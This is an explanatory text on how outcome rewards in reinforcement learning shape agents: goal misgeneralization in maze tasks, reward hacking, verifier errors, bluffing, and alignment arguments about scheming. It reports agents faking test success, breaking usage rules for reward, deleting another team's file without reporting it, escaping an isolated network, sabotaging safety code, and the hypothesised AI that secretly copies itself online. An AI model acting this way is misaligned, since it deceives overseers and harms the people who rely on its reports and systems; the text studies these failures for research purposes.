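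The theory was tested on three tasks in mazes of 13 × 13 cells. In the first two, a mouse earned 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The proxy goal was reaching a corner in the first task and reaching a dish that usually held the cheese in the second. In the third task, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests and earned 1 per chest. The training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time in the test levels collecting more than it needed.

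Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed these shares of distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization:

| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 10% needed for the corner task is twenty times the share in the worked example. With a share of 1%, every regret-based method avoided misgeneralization on this task. The strongest version copied and edited high-regret levels and used a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return in each. It worked on all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

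That version needed the solution to every maze, which designers rarely have. A more practical version used the agent's highest return so far in a level to estimate the best possible return. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on the keys task. High returns were unlikely to happen by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary could easily underestimate how much better the agent could have done.

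Longer training helped only a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish task were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on details of the setup. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the mouse six input layers showing where the dish was and only one for the cheese, to make the mouse more likely to pursue the dish. With one layer for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Neither 10% nor the 2% that was enough in CoinRun should therefore be treated as a safe share for other tasks.

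### Whether sparse reward is to blame

The CoinRun agent and the mice that looked for cheese failed with completion rewards, but making those rewards dense would not have separated the two goals. While the cheese is in the corner, every step closer to the cheese is also a step closer to the corner. Rewards for approaching the cheese and for approaching the corner are therefore equal at every step and lead to the same updates.

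Agents with frequent rewards can also learn unintended goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert in the same environment visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing reward.

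In another of their examples, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses it when monsters attack, and can pick up shields for protection. Training episodes were short, so monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have collected apples. Feedback along the way did not prevent either failure, because the situations that would have exposed the wrong goal were missing from training or too rare.

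The best case for blaming sparse reward comes from Langosco and colleagues' own version of the keys task. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key. They suggest that it may have learned to value keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and they expect agents in general to prefer proxies that are denser or simpler than the intended goal. This is plausible, since an agent can learn faster about events that happen often, but the experiment didn't vary how sparse the reward was.

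Sparse reward can also make it harder to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the mouse trains with GRPO and is in one of the five mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. If all 16 attempts go to the corner and miss the cheese, the mouse learns nothing from that maze, even though it separates the two goals. With a reward for each step toward the cheese, attempts that happened to go nearer would score higher, and the mouse could start to learn from the difference.

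With a dense reward, the mouse may therefore need fewer distinguishing mazes, but it would still need some. Researchers could test this by training the same mouse on the same 1,000 mazes with each reward, then comparing how often it finds the cheese in new places.

### When rewards for steps separate two goals

Rewarding individual steps can help if the two goals lead to the same result by different routes. Rewarding Google Research's agent for obeying each written direction would penalize routes that ignored the directions, even in the training grids. But a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse take the same steps in training, so no reward based on their behaviour can favour one over the other.

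| Intended goal | Proxy | Different steps in training? | Effect of rewarding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the corner, where the cheese always is | No | Favours neither |
| Visit spheres in order | Follow the expert | No | Favours neither |
| Open chests | Collect keys | Few, while chests are plentiful | Paying for keys rewards the proxy |
| Follow directions to the goal | Reach the goal by any route | Yes | Paying for each direction followed separates them |

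In the third case, rewarding only the keys the agent needs would have made no difference during training. Langosco and colleagues' training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key. This reward would have differed from one given for every key only when the agent reached a maze with more keys than chests.

Rewarding intermediate steps can also introduce a proxy. In CoinRun, distance travelled to the right is an obvious measure of progress, but rewarding it would teach the agent the goal that later failed. This reward could also undo some of the benefit of moving the coin in 2% of levels, since the agent would get some reward for running past the coin.

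Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer watches an agent behave optimally and tries to work out its reward function, supports the emphasis on varied situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the observer may fail. First, some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, like the same prices in dollars and cents. These lead to the same behaviour everywhere, so confusing them does no harm. Second, some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer watched but to different behaviour elsewhere, as with the cheese and the corner.

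Amin and Singh prove that the observer can eliminate this harmful ambiguity by watching the agent in a small number of well-chosen environments, provided the observer has complete freedom to decide where each action leads. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which several experts with the same reward, each facing different dynamics, reveal that reward up to a constant.

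More data from the same environment may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. The paper builds on Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, which explains why guidance from a potential can't break a tie between the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies.

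Any extra reward that breaks such a tie must therefore change which policies are best. This is useful when the completion reward left out something the designer cares about, like obeying the directions. But the designer is then specifying a new objective, which may also be wrong.

These proofs concern what an observer could infer from idealized agents in finite, fully observed environments. Training a neural network doesn't involve comparing every reward function that fits its experience, and the network may learn the intended goal even when others fit equally well. The proofs still indicate where the missing information must come from, which in the cheese and corner example is mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

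Designers can sometimes create those situations without knowing which proxy to worry about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let their adversary move the cheese at random, it produced distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization, even though the original training mix had no such levels. A completion reward makes this variety easier to add, because the designer can move the cheese without working out a new route for the mouse. In a real task, it is much harder to vary everything that might matter and still have a correct reward in each new situation.

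## How outcome rewards reinforce any method that passes the check

An outcome reward can go wrong even when the situation is familiar and the goal is clear, because it gives the same score to every method that produces a passing result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a loss of information. The evaluator reduces many behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same reward.

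Methods with equal scores don't become equally common, though. Suppose a coding agent properly repairs a faulty program in 1% of its attempts. In another 20% it uses a trick, writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The other 79% fail. Both successful methods score 1 and the average score is 0.21, so each has an advantage of 0.79. In the simple setting that Shang and colleagues analysed, the push on a method equals its probability times its advantage. The push is about 0.008 for the repair and 0.158 for the trick, so it is twenty times as strong for the trick. If training continues until only 1% of attempts fail, the trick accounts for almost 99% of attempts and proper repairs fall to about 0.3%, even though every repair passes.

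The calculation assumes that the two methods have nothing in common and that both always pass. If the trick passed only half the time, training would still favour it at first but would eventually return to proper repairs, as long as the agent still tried them often enough. Outcome rewards therefore penalize unreliable methods, but they can't distinguish a good method from a bad one that passes just as often. In that case, the model usually ends up using whichever method it finds more easily.

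### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A language model can get a maths problem right because two mistakes cancel out, or because it guessed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, measured how closely rewards follow the quality of the reasoning in such cases. They had a model with 7 billion parameters write several solutions to each of a set of maths and programming questions. A program determined whether each final result was right. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers, scored the validity of the intermediate steps. The rewards followed this pattern:

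| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | High | Nearly as low as for a thoroughly bad solution |
| Flawed reasoning | About as high as for a sound solution | Low |

For a plain outcome reward, this pattern follows from the definition. More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues also report it for process reward models, which are neural networks that score individual steps. They attribute this to the training data, which usually consists of solutions sorted by whether the final answer was right. A reward for each step can therefore still depend mostly on the outcome.

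Wang and colleagues blame such rewards for models' failures on reworded or harder questions. They may be right, but this measurement covered only finished solutions, so it doesn't show that flawed reasoning becomes more common during training. Pure luck should tend to become less common, because it doesn't repeat. On yes-or-no questions, guessing passes half the time, so training will gradually favour sound reasoning that passes 90% of the time. But if the sound method is long and slips ruin half the attempts, it passes no more often than guessing, so the reward doesn't favour it.

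Shortcuts that work reliably on the training questions are a more lasting problem. For example, a model might apply the same formula whenever a question contains the word "average". If that formula is right for every such question in training, the model earns the same reward whether it understands the question or applies the formula out of habit, just as the agent earned the same reward whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner.

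### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Answering then earns an average reward of p and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a model with a 1% chance of being right gets a higher average reward by answering, and sounding certain doesn't lower that reward.

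A penalty c for wrong answers changes the incentive. Answering now earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this reward on a small model that answered school maths problems and was right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that success rate, the break-even penalty is about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems, although it could have solved many more. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. A penalty meant to discourage guessing can therefore teach a model to say it doesn't know when it does.

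Their main experiments concern a harder case, in which the verifier can confirm one answer but not the other. The model has to decide whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and running the program confirms this. No set of tests can generally confirm "correct". The reward therefore pays a fixed amount b for "correct", whatever the truth, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. Honesty pays better when

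pr / b > 1.

One of the models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on two code models, the maths problems, and four versions of a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. None of the runs above the threshold ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked answer. Some runs that started slightly below it recovered. On one logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, the model became much less honest in all four runs, then recovered to giving honest answers on 68–85% of the relevant problems. The share of its honest attempts that were valid had risen from 77% to 86–87%, which lifted the ratio above 1.

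To test whether this improvement made the difference, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as the starting model's attempts had been valid. Getting better therefore earned no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs but survived in five of the nine runs with a real checker. The title calls honesty a race because the model's honest attempts have to improve before bluffing replaces them.

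Rewarding the honest answer much more creates a different error, because an update on one program also affects the model's verdicts on others. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a high ratio and then lowering it worked better. On a harder logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where the original model fell to between 4% and 15%.

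The bluffing models could still tell the cases apart, and training had changed what they reported more than what they represented internally. On one logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. After honesty collapsed, the same classifier still ranked the cases correctly 92–99% of the time when given one of each kind.

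The models were small, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unverified answers. Both answers in the logic task can be certified, and when only certified answers were rewarded, the models stayed at least 90% honest. The unverifiable case is still realistic, because tests can show that a program is wrong but rarely that it is right.

### Errors that a verifier accepts

A verifier makes a *false positive* error when it accepts a wrong result. Software tests do this whenever a program passes them but fails on inputs they don't cover. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training makes such errors more common. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.)

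Let A be the share of a model's responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is A(1 − q). The average reward is A. Suppose A rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%. The average reward rises by half, but the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth climb toward higher reward and prove that q grows exactly when

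(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions of parameter change that most quickly raise the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones raises the log-probability of accepted errors more than that of correct responses. Learning the output format that a test expects might have this effect.

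In a simulation where 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose. When 30% were wrong at the start, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had already learned to copy the hint before GRPO, because 30% of the examples used to prepare it did so. The experiment therefore shows how much GRPO can reinforce a shortcut the model has already learned, but gives little evidence of how often a model would discover one.

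More data from the same verifier wouldn't have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that uses only this record can't reliably tell the two cases apart. A monitor with other information about correctness can do better, for instance by recognizing code that overwrites its own tests. In the digit task, the researchers audited accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to adjust the updates. Correctness then reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

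### Ordinary tests with ordinary gaps

False positives in real test suites are systematic, because a suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. If a verifier instead flipped verdicts at random, a wrong program that passed once would probably fail the next time, and the errors would tend to average out.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a different set of about a hundred per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 updates each time, then scored both on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

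The models trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the weaker tests had rewarded but that failed the larger set, and found genuine errors in about 48% of them. The rest failed because of problems with the tests. The share of false positives stayed at its initial level throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

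The two experiments' results may differ because a single trick could work more widely in the digit task. Copying the hint passed on every prompt there, so that habit alone could earn almost all the reward. Zhang's wrong programs were mostly real attempts with errors specific to their tasks. In the largest category, all 55 were different, which left little for the model to generalize. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a common pattern, and Zhang limits the conclusions to small models and 400 updates.

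### Real work by forbidden means

A reward can measure the result accurately and still reinforce the wrong method. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks with explicit rules about how an agent may work. In one, the agent completes computing jobs with local resources and a limited number of external requests. The software doesn't block requests beyond the limit, and they get more real work done, so they raise the reward. The agent can always complete the task within the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any permitted strategy.

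Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mix of tasks, only 25% of which contained such a conflict. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9% of test attempts with a limited allowance. Having fewer conflicts in the training tasks slowed this down. At an earlier stage, the rate was 18.8% with the mix and 81.3% when every training task contained a conflict.

In a second task, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. The reward depended on the published report, so the agent could earn it without a working repair, which is the usual kind of false positive. During training, the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

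Shen then added a penalty of 1 to the final reward if the agent had broken any rule during the attempt. In principle, a penalty like this makes compliance the best strategy if it exceeds the gap between the best forbidden result and the best permitted one. For the task with external requests, the results were:

| | Before training | Reward for work alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed within the rules, limited allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
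| Profitable violations, limited allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, limited allowance (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Penalizing violations eliminated nearly all the extra work that ordinary training had produced under the limited allowance. Under the larger allowance, the model kept most of its improvement. A designer who looked only at the amount of real work would have preferred the model that broke the rules.

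Because Shen designed the tasks so that cheating increased the reward, these rates don't show how often it does so in ordinary training. The penalty also relied on a program that could detect every violation, which is much harder to provide for open-ended work.

### Whether cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to misbehave in many other ways. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of a few ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents or through its prompt. One method was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where these methods worked.

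The model learned to cheat on tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

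When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time it could.

In 2026, other researchers tried to produce the same effect through reinforcement learning alone. They trained two released models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating, without telling them how to cheat. Both learned to do it. GPT-OSS replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on some new tasks, mostly ones similar to those in training, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests for sabotage and similar behaviour. The one exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Telling the model during training that cheating was evil did not stop it from cheating or change these results.

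The UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's work came out in between:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Reinforcement learning alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | A pretrained model | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, in two sizes each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b |
| Told how to cheat? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Competitive programming with three known tricks | Varied, mostly software engineering |
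| Wider misbehaviour | Consistent | Some, but inconsistent | Almost none |

Telling the model about cheating in advance is an obvious possible cause, since documents that describe reward hacking may lead the model to connect it with other bad behaviour. But the documents can't be essential, because Anthropic and the institute both saw some wider misbehaviour when only the prompt mentioned the tricks. The choice of model probably matters too, although Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code.

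The variety of tricks may also have affected the results. A model that needs many tricks might learn only those techniques, and not the more general lesson about itself that it might learn from using one trick everywhere. The later training may also have been too short or too weak, especially for Kimi, which was difficult to train. These experiments changed several things at once, so we can't tell from them which difference was responsible. They do show that reward hacking can lead to much broader misbehaviour, but doesn't always.

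### Cheating by released models

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

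The rates do not show which training rewards were responsible, because the tracker tests only finished models. A developer might get a low rate by using better verifiers or by adding safety training afterwards. Rates also vary within a company. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

A low average rate can also hide rare but serious cases. Shen recounts an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents looking for solutions to their tasks exploited security weaknesses to get out of their isolated network and enter another organization's systems.

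### Whether denser rewards reduce hacking

A common view is that feedback along the way leaves less room for cheating, because the agent has to satisfy more than a final check. But sparse rewards may offer fewer openings to exploit, since every extra reward for progress gives the agent something else to collect without doing the task, as the boat did when it circled the same targets.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared rewarding models only when a program passed all its tests with giving partial credit for each test passed. Models started reward hacking slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

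Partial credit is denser than all-or-nothing scoring but is still an outcome reward, so a program that fakes its results can get full marks under either. Suppose one of 16 attempts fakes a perfect score and the other 15 honestly fail. With all-or-nothing scoring, GRPO gives the fake an advantage of 3.87. If partial credit gives eight of the honest attempts 0.2 and the other seven 0.6, the fake's advantage falls to about 2.4, but training still favours it by a wide margin because the next best attempts get only about 0.7.

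The comparison therefore doesn't test rewards for good intermediate steps, and it gives little support to either view. Apart from any effect on hacking, partial credit has mixed results in programming, as it did on other tasks. *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that rewarding the share of tests passed leaves fewer groups of attempts that the model can't learn from, but can produce a worse final model than all-or-nothing scoring.

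Unlike partial credit, Shen's penalty depended on how the agent had worked and did not make feedback more frequent, because it came with the rest of the reward at the end of the attempt. The rate of profitable violations was 70.8% without the penalty and 0% with it. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison with partial credit, but the contrast is what one would expect. To discourage a shortcut, a reward has to give lower scores to attempts that use it, and more frequent feedback does this only if it depends on something the shortcut changes.

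## What aims an agent may acquire from outcome rewards

The penalty in Shen's experiment stopped the model from breaking rules for profit, but the result doesn't show why. The model may have come to treat the rules as binding, or it may have learned only that violations lower the reward. Either kind of model would earn the same scores in training, but the two would behave differently once nobody was checking for violations. Alignment researchers therefore ask what aims a policy has acquired, as well as what it does. Most of their arguments concern systems more capable than today's, and several of their premises are untested.

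### Subgoals that become goals

Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent may come to value things that reliably precede reward, such as resources or information, for their own sake. Resources and information help with many different tasks, so training on varied tasks repeatedly reinforces the habit of acquiring them.

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks, each with a different final goal. In 600 of them, getting money first raises the chance of success from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. With GRPO, getting money receives an average push of about +0.26 in those tasks. In the other 400, money makes no difference and the push averages zero, so the average over all tasks is about +0.16. Pursuing any one final goal earns reward in only one of the 1,000 tasks. Training discourages getting money only when it uses up time that a task needed.

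The contentious premise is that the agent keeps seeking such things when they no longer help. A good enough planner that wants only the cheese will pick up a key only if a door is locked. But working this out every time takes more effort than relying on a stored judgement that keys are good. In a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares learned habits to a cache of the patterns that planning would otherwise have to produce.

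Many learning methods store judgements of value in a critic, which predicts future reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a key that the mouse always picks up ten steps before the cheese gets a predicted return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. This prediction is correct as long as cheese follows.

The best reply is that further training corrects the mistake. If the mouse keeps picking up keys and no cheese follows, the prediction falls. If each failure lowers it by a tenth of its current value, 22 failures take it below a tenth of its original value. A misplaced value should therefore survive mainly in situations that training leaves out, or after training has stopped. The agents that collected more keys than they had chests to open were in that position, and they are the clearest evidence for the contentious premise. But they operated in small mazes, so they are weak evidence about whether a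 large model would adopt money or influence as an aim.

When a long task has a single final reward, the designer names no subgoals, so the agent has to find its own, and the designer may not know which ones it has found. The extra steps before the reward also make planning afresh more demanding and stored judgements more useful. On the other hand, a designer who rewards steps rewards subgoals directly, which was enough to keep Marklund and colleagues' mouse in its tunnel. An agent rewarded only for completion gets nothing for a key on its own. So sparse rewards plausibly make an agent's subgoals harder to predict, but there is no clear reason to expect the agent to value them more, and the keys-and-chests experiments can't settle this.

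### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

Byrnes's argument starts from errors in the reward. He considers maximizing sparse rewards in complex environments a capability problem, and expects developers to solve it on the way to AI that can do most of what people can. For example, a person might give such a system $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if they can later withdraw a billion dollars. They would wait a year before pressing it, to check for law-breaking and other misconduct. This reward is extremely sparse, and the person doesn't need to know anything about business to give it. Byrnes thinks this arrangement would work until the system became capable enough to take control of the button.

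One objection is that errors in a reward also limit an agent's capability. An agent that learns to write papers that look right but aren't is of little use, so developers would have to fix the reward before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes answers that people can wait to give the reward until they are sure the work was good. Waiting deals with the errors that people eventually notice, which are the ones that cost developers money, but not with those they never notice.

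In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes examines what an agent learns from such errors. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. This includes both outcome rewards and rewards for each visible step, so his argument would also apply to a denser reward.

With a reward of this kind, a penalty for lying in practice punishes only the lies that overseers catch. Because overseers will miss some violations, training reinforces "follow the rules" only some of the time, while it consistently reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes expects the agent to end up with the second motivation.

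Some made-up numbers show how strong this incentive is. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the reward by 0.3, an overseer who sees it deducts 1, and the overseer is watching 90% of the time. If the agent can tell when nobody is watching, its options look like this:

| What the agent does | Average gain when the overseer watches 90% of the time | When the overseer watches 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
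| Never breaks the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Always breaks it | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| Breaks it only when unwatched | +0.03 | +0.003 |

As Byrnes points out, better oversight doesn't change which option is best. But it makes that option's advantage ten times smaller, and training that stops within 1% of the best possible return could easily miss it, just as it could miss the cheese in five mazes out of a thousand. Byrnes grants that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best policy.

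His last premise is that the habit develops into *scheming*, meaning pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do something extreme. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and power. Such a copy would help with almost any aim. For example, if the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters.

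One objection to Byrnes's argument is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, so a network should learn it more readily. Byrnes replies that existing agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions affect reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Another objection is that developers could give the AI fake opportunities to misbehave and penalize it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for a few escape attempts. He would still expect the prisoner to leave if a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open.

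The comparison assumes part of what it should prove, which is that the model already has a desire that punishment can't remove. The prisoner wanted freedom before any punishment, but a model forms many of its aims during the training in question. Byrnes would answer that a model already rewarded for breaking rules undetected has such a desire too, so the traps teach it when it will get caught. Whether that is true depends on how early in training the traps begin and how often the model has been rewarded for undetected rule-breaking by then, and an experiment could vary both.

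A third objection is that developers routinely train language models on human feedback, and the models don't plot to seize power. Byrnes agrees, but says that these models get most of their ability from pretraining and little from this type of reinforcement learning. He restricts his argument to systems whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and he doesn't think language models had reached that point in 2025. He worries, though, that more training on verifiable rewards will dilute the good behaviour that pretraining provides. He is mainly writing about a kind of AI that nobody has built, so his conclusion remains untested.

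### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

If an agent exploits errors in its reward because its desires match that reward too closely, developers might stop adjusting the desires before they match that well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explores this approach but finds no good version of it.

Byrnes describes an agent with two learning processes. One learns how the world works, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other adjusts what the agent wants so that its desires predict reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. If this second process runs long enough, the agent's desires fit the reward function, including its errors, and the agent games it. Byrnes treats this as specification gaming, in which updates make the agent's desires worse. If the process stops too soon, the agent may be left with a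 loose proxy, which Byrnes treats as goal misgeneralization, a failure to update desires.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 5 of every 1,000 mazes, and in another 5 the mouse can trip a faulty cheese sensor without reaching the cheese. Learning about either exception raises the average return by about the same amount. Training long enough to teach the mouse to look for cheese will probably also teach it about the sensor, which makes it difficult to decide when to stop.

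Stopping training early is a standard remedy in machine learning for *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. It works when the true pattern is simple and the model learns it first. Byrnes doubts that an agent learns desires in this order. "Don't be misleading" doesn't seem simpler to him than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the agent to keep track of what another person believes. He expects the agent to learn "don't get caught" first, because it is directly connected to the other person's visible annoyance, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

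If developers freeze an agent's desires, which ones it keeps depends on what it happened to learn first, and possibly on the random numbers used in training. Brown and Young's agents showed a mild form of this when swapping two stages of training changed their preferences. Byrnes calls this dependence a minor danger because people could still make some guesses about the outcome. He worries more about what he calls *concept extrapolation*. Even if developers could make an AI desire "human flourishing" and then fix that desire in place, its concept of flourishing would still change as it learned more. A person who meets a strange new case can think it over and consult their own feelings about it, but an AI without those feelings would have only the old concept, which may not give a clear answer.

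Byrnes is more hopeful about pausing some updates and not others. Most people don't learn to cheat their absent friends, although they would often get away with it. He suggests that the brain updates its reactions to other people mainly when they are physically present, and keeps using those reactions without updating them when they aren't. A reward built on this principle would depend on what the agent is thinking, so it wouldn't be behaviorist.

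This is a conjecture about neuroscience, and a reader's reply to the essay gives a reason to doubt it. For much of history, people lived next to slaves and saw their suffering without objecting. The reader concludes that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which an AI can also learn from text. If that is right, a language model may start reinforcement learning with fairly decent aims, and the main question is whether the training erodes them.

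### When it pays to think about reward

An agent might also come to aim at reward itself. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that it will. In the policy gradient, the reward only scales the update, and the policy doesn't observe it. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the successful actions, which in a mouse might be thoughts about cheese or corners. Reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the mouse already has some.

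The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a *reward-seeker*, which is roughly an agent that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. In the essay's extreme example, a policy that memorized a good action for every training situation would earn full reward without representing reward at all.

But language models learn from pretraining what graders and tests are. If a model occasionally reasons about what the tests will check, training can make this reasoning more common. According to the *behavioural selection model*, any pattern of reasoning that correlates with high reward becomes more common during training. Turner's argument relies on the same mechanism, but the two differ on which thoughts the agent is likely to have in the first place, and on whether thoughts about reward lead to higher reward than the alternatives.

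*Physics of RL* turns the selection model into a set of equations. It sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't, and lets both kinds improve with practice. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, s_R their success rate, and s_L the success rate of the others. If the policy stores p as log-odds, the push on them is

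p(1 − p) · (s_R − s_L)

Training makes reasoning about the grader more common only if that reasoning raises the success rate, and the increase is slow while such reasoning is rare. Meanwhile, the model also gets better at the task without it. Once the success rate without such reasoning (s_L) matches the rate with it (s_R), training no longer favors the reasoning. Reward-seeking can therefore become common only if it does so before the two rates match.

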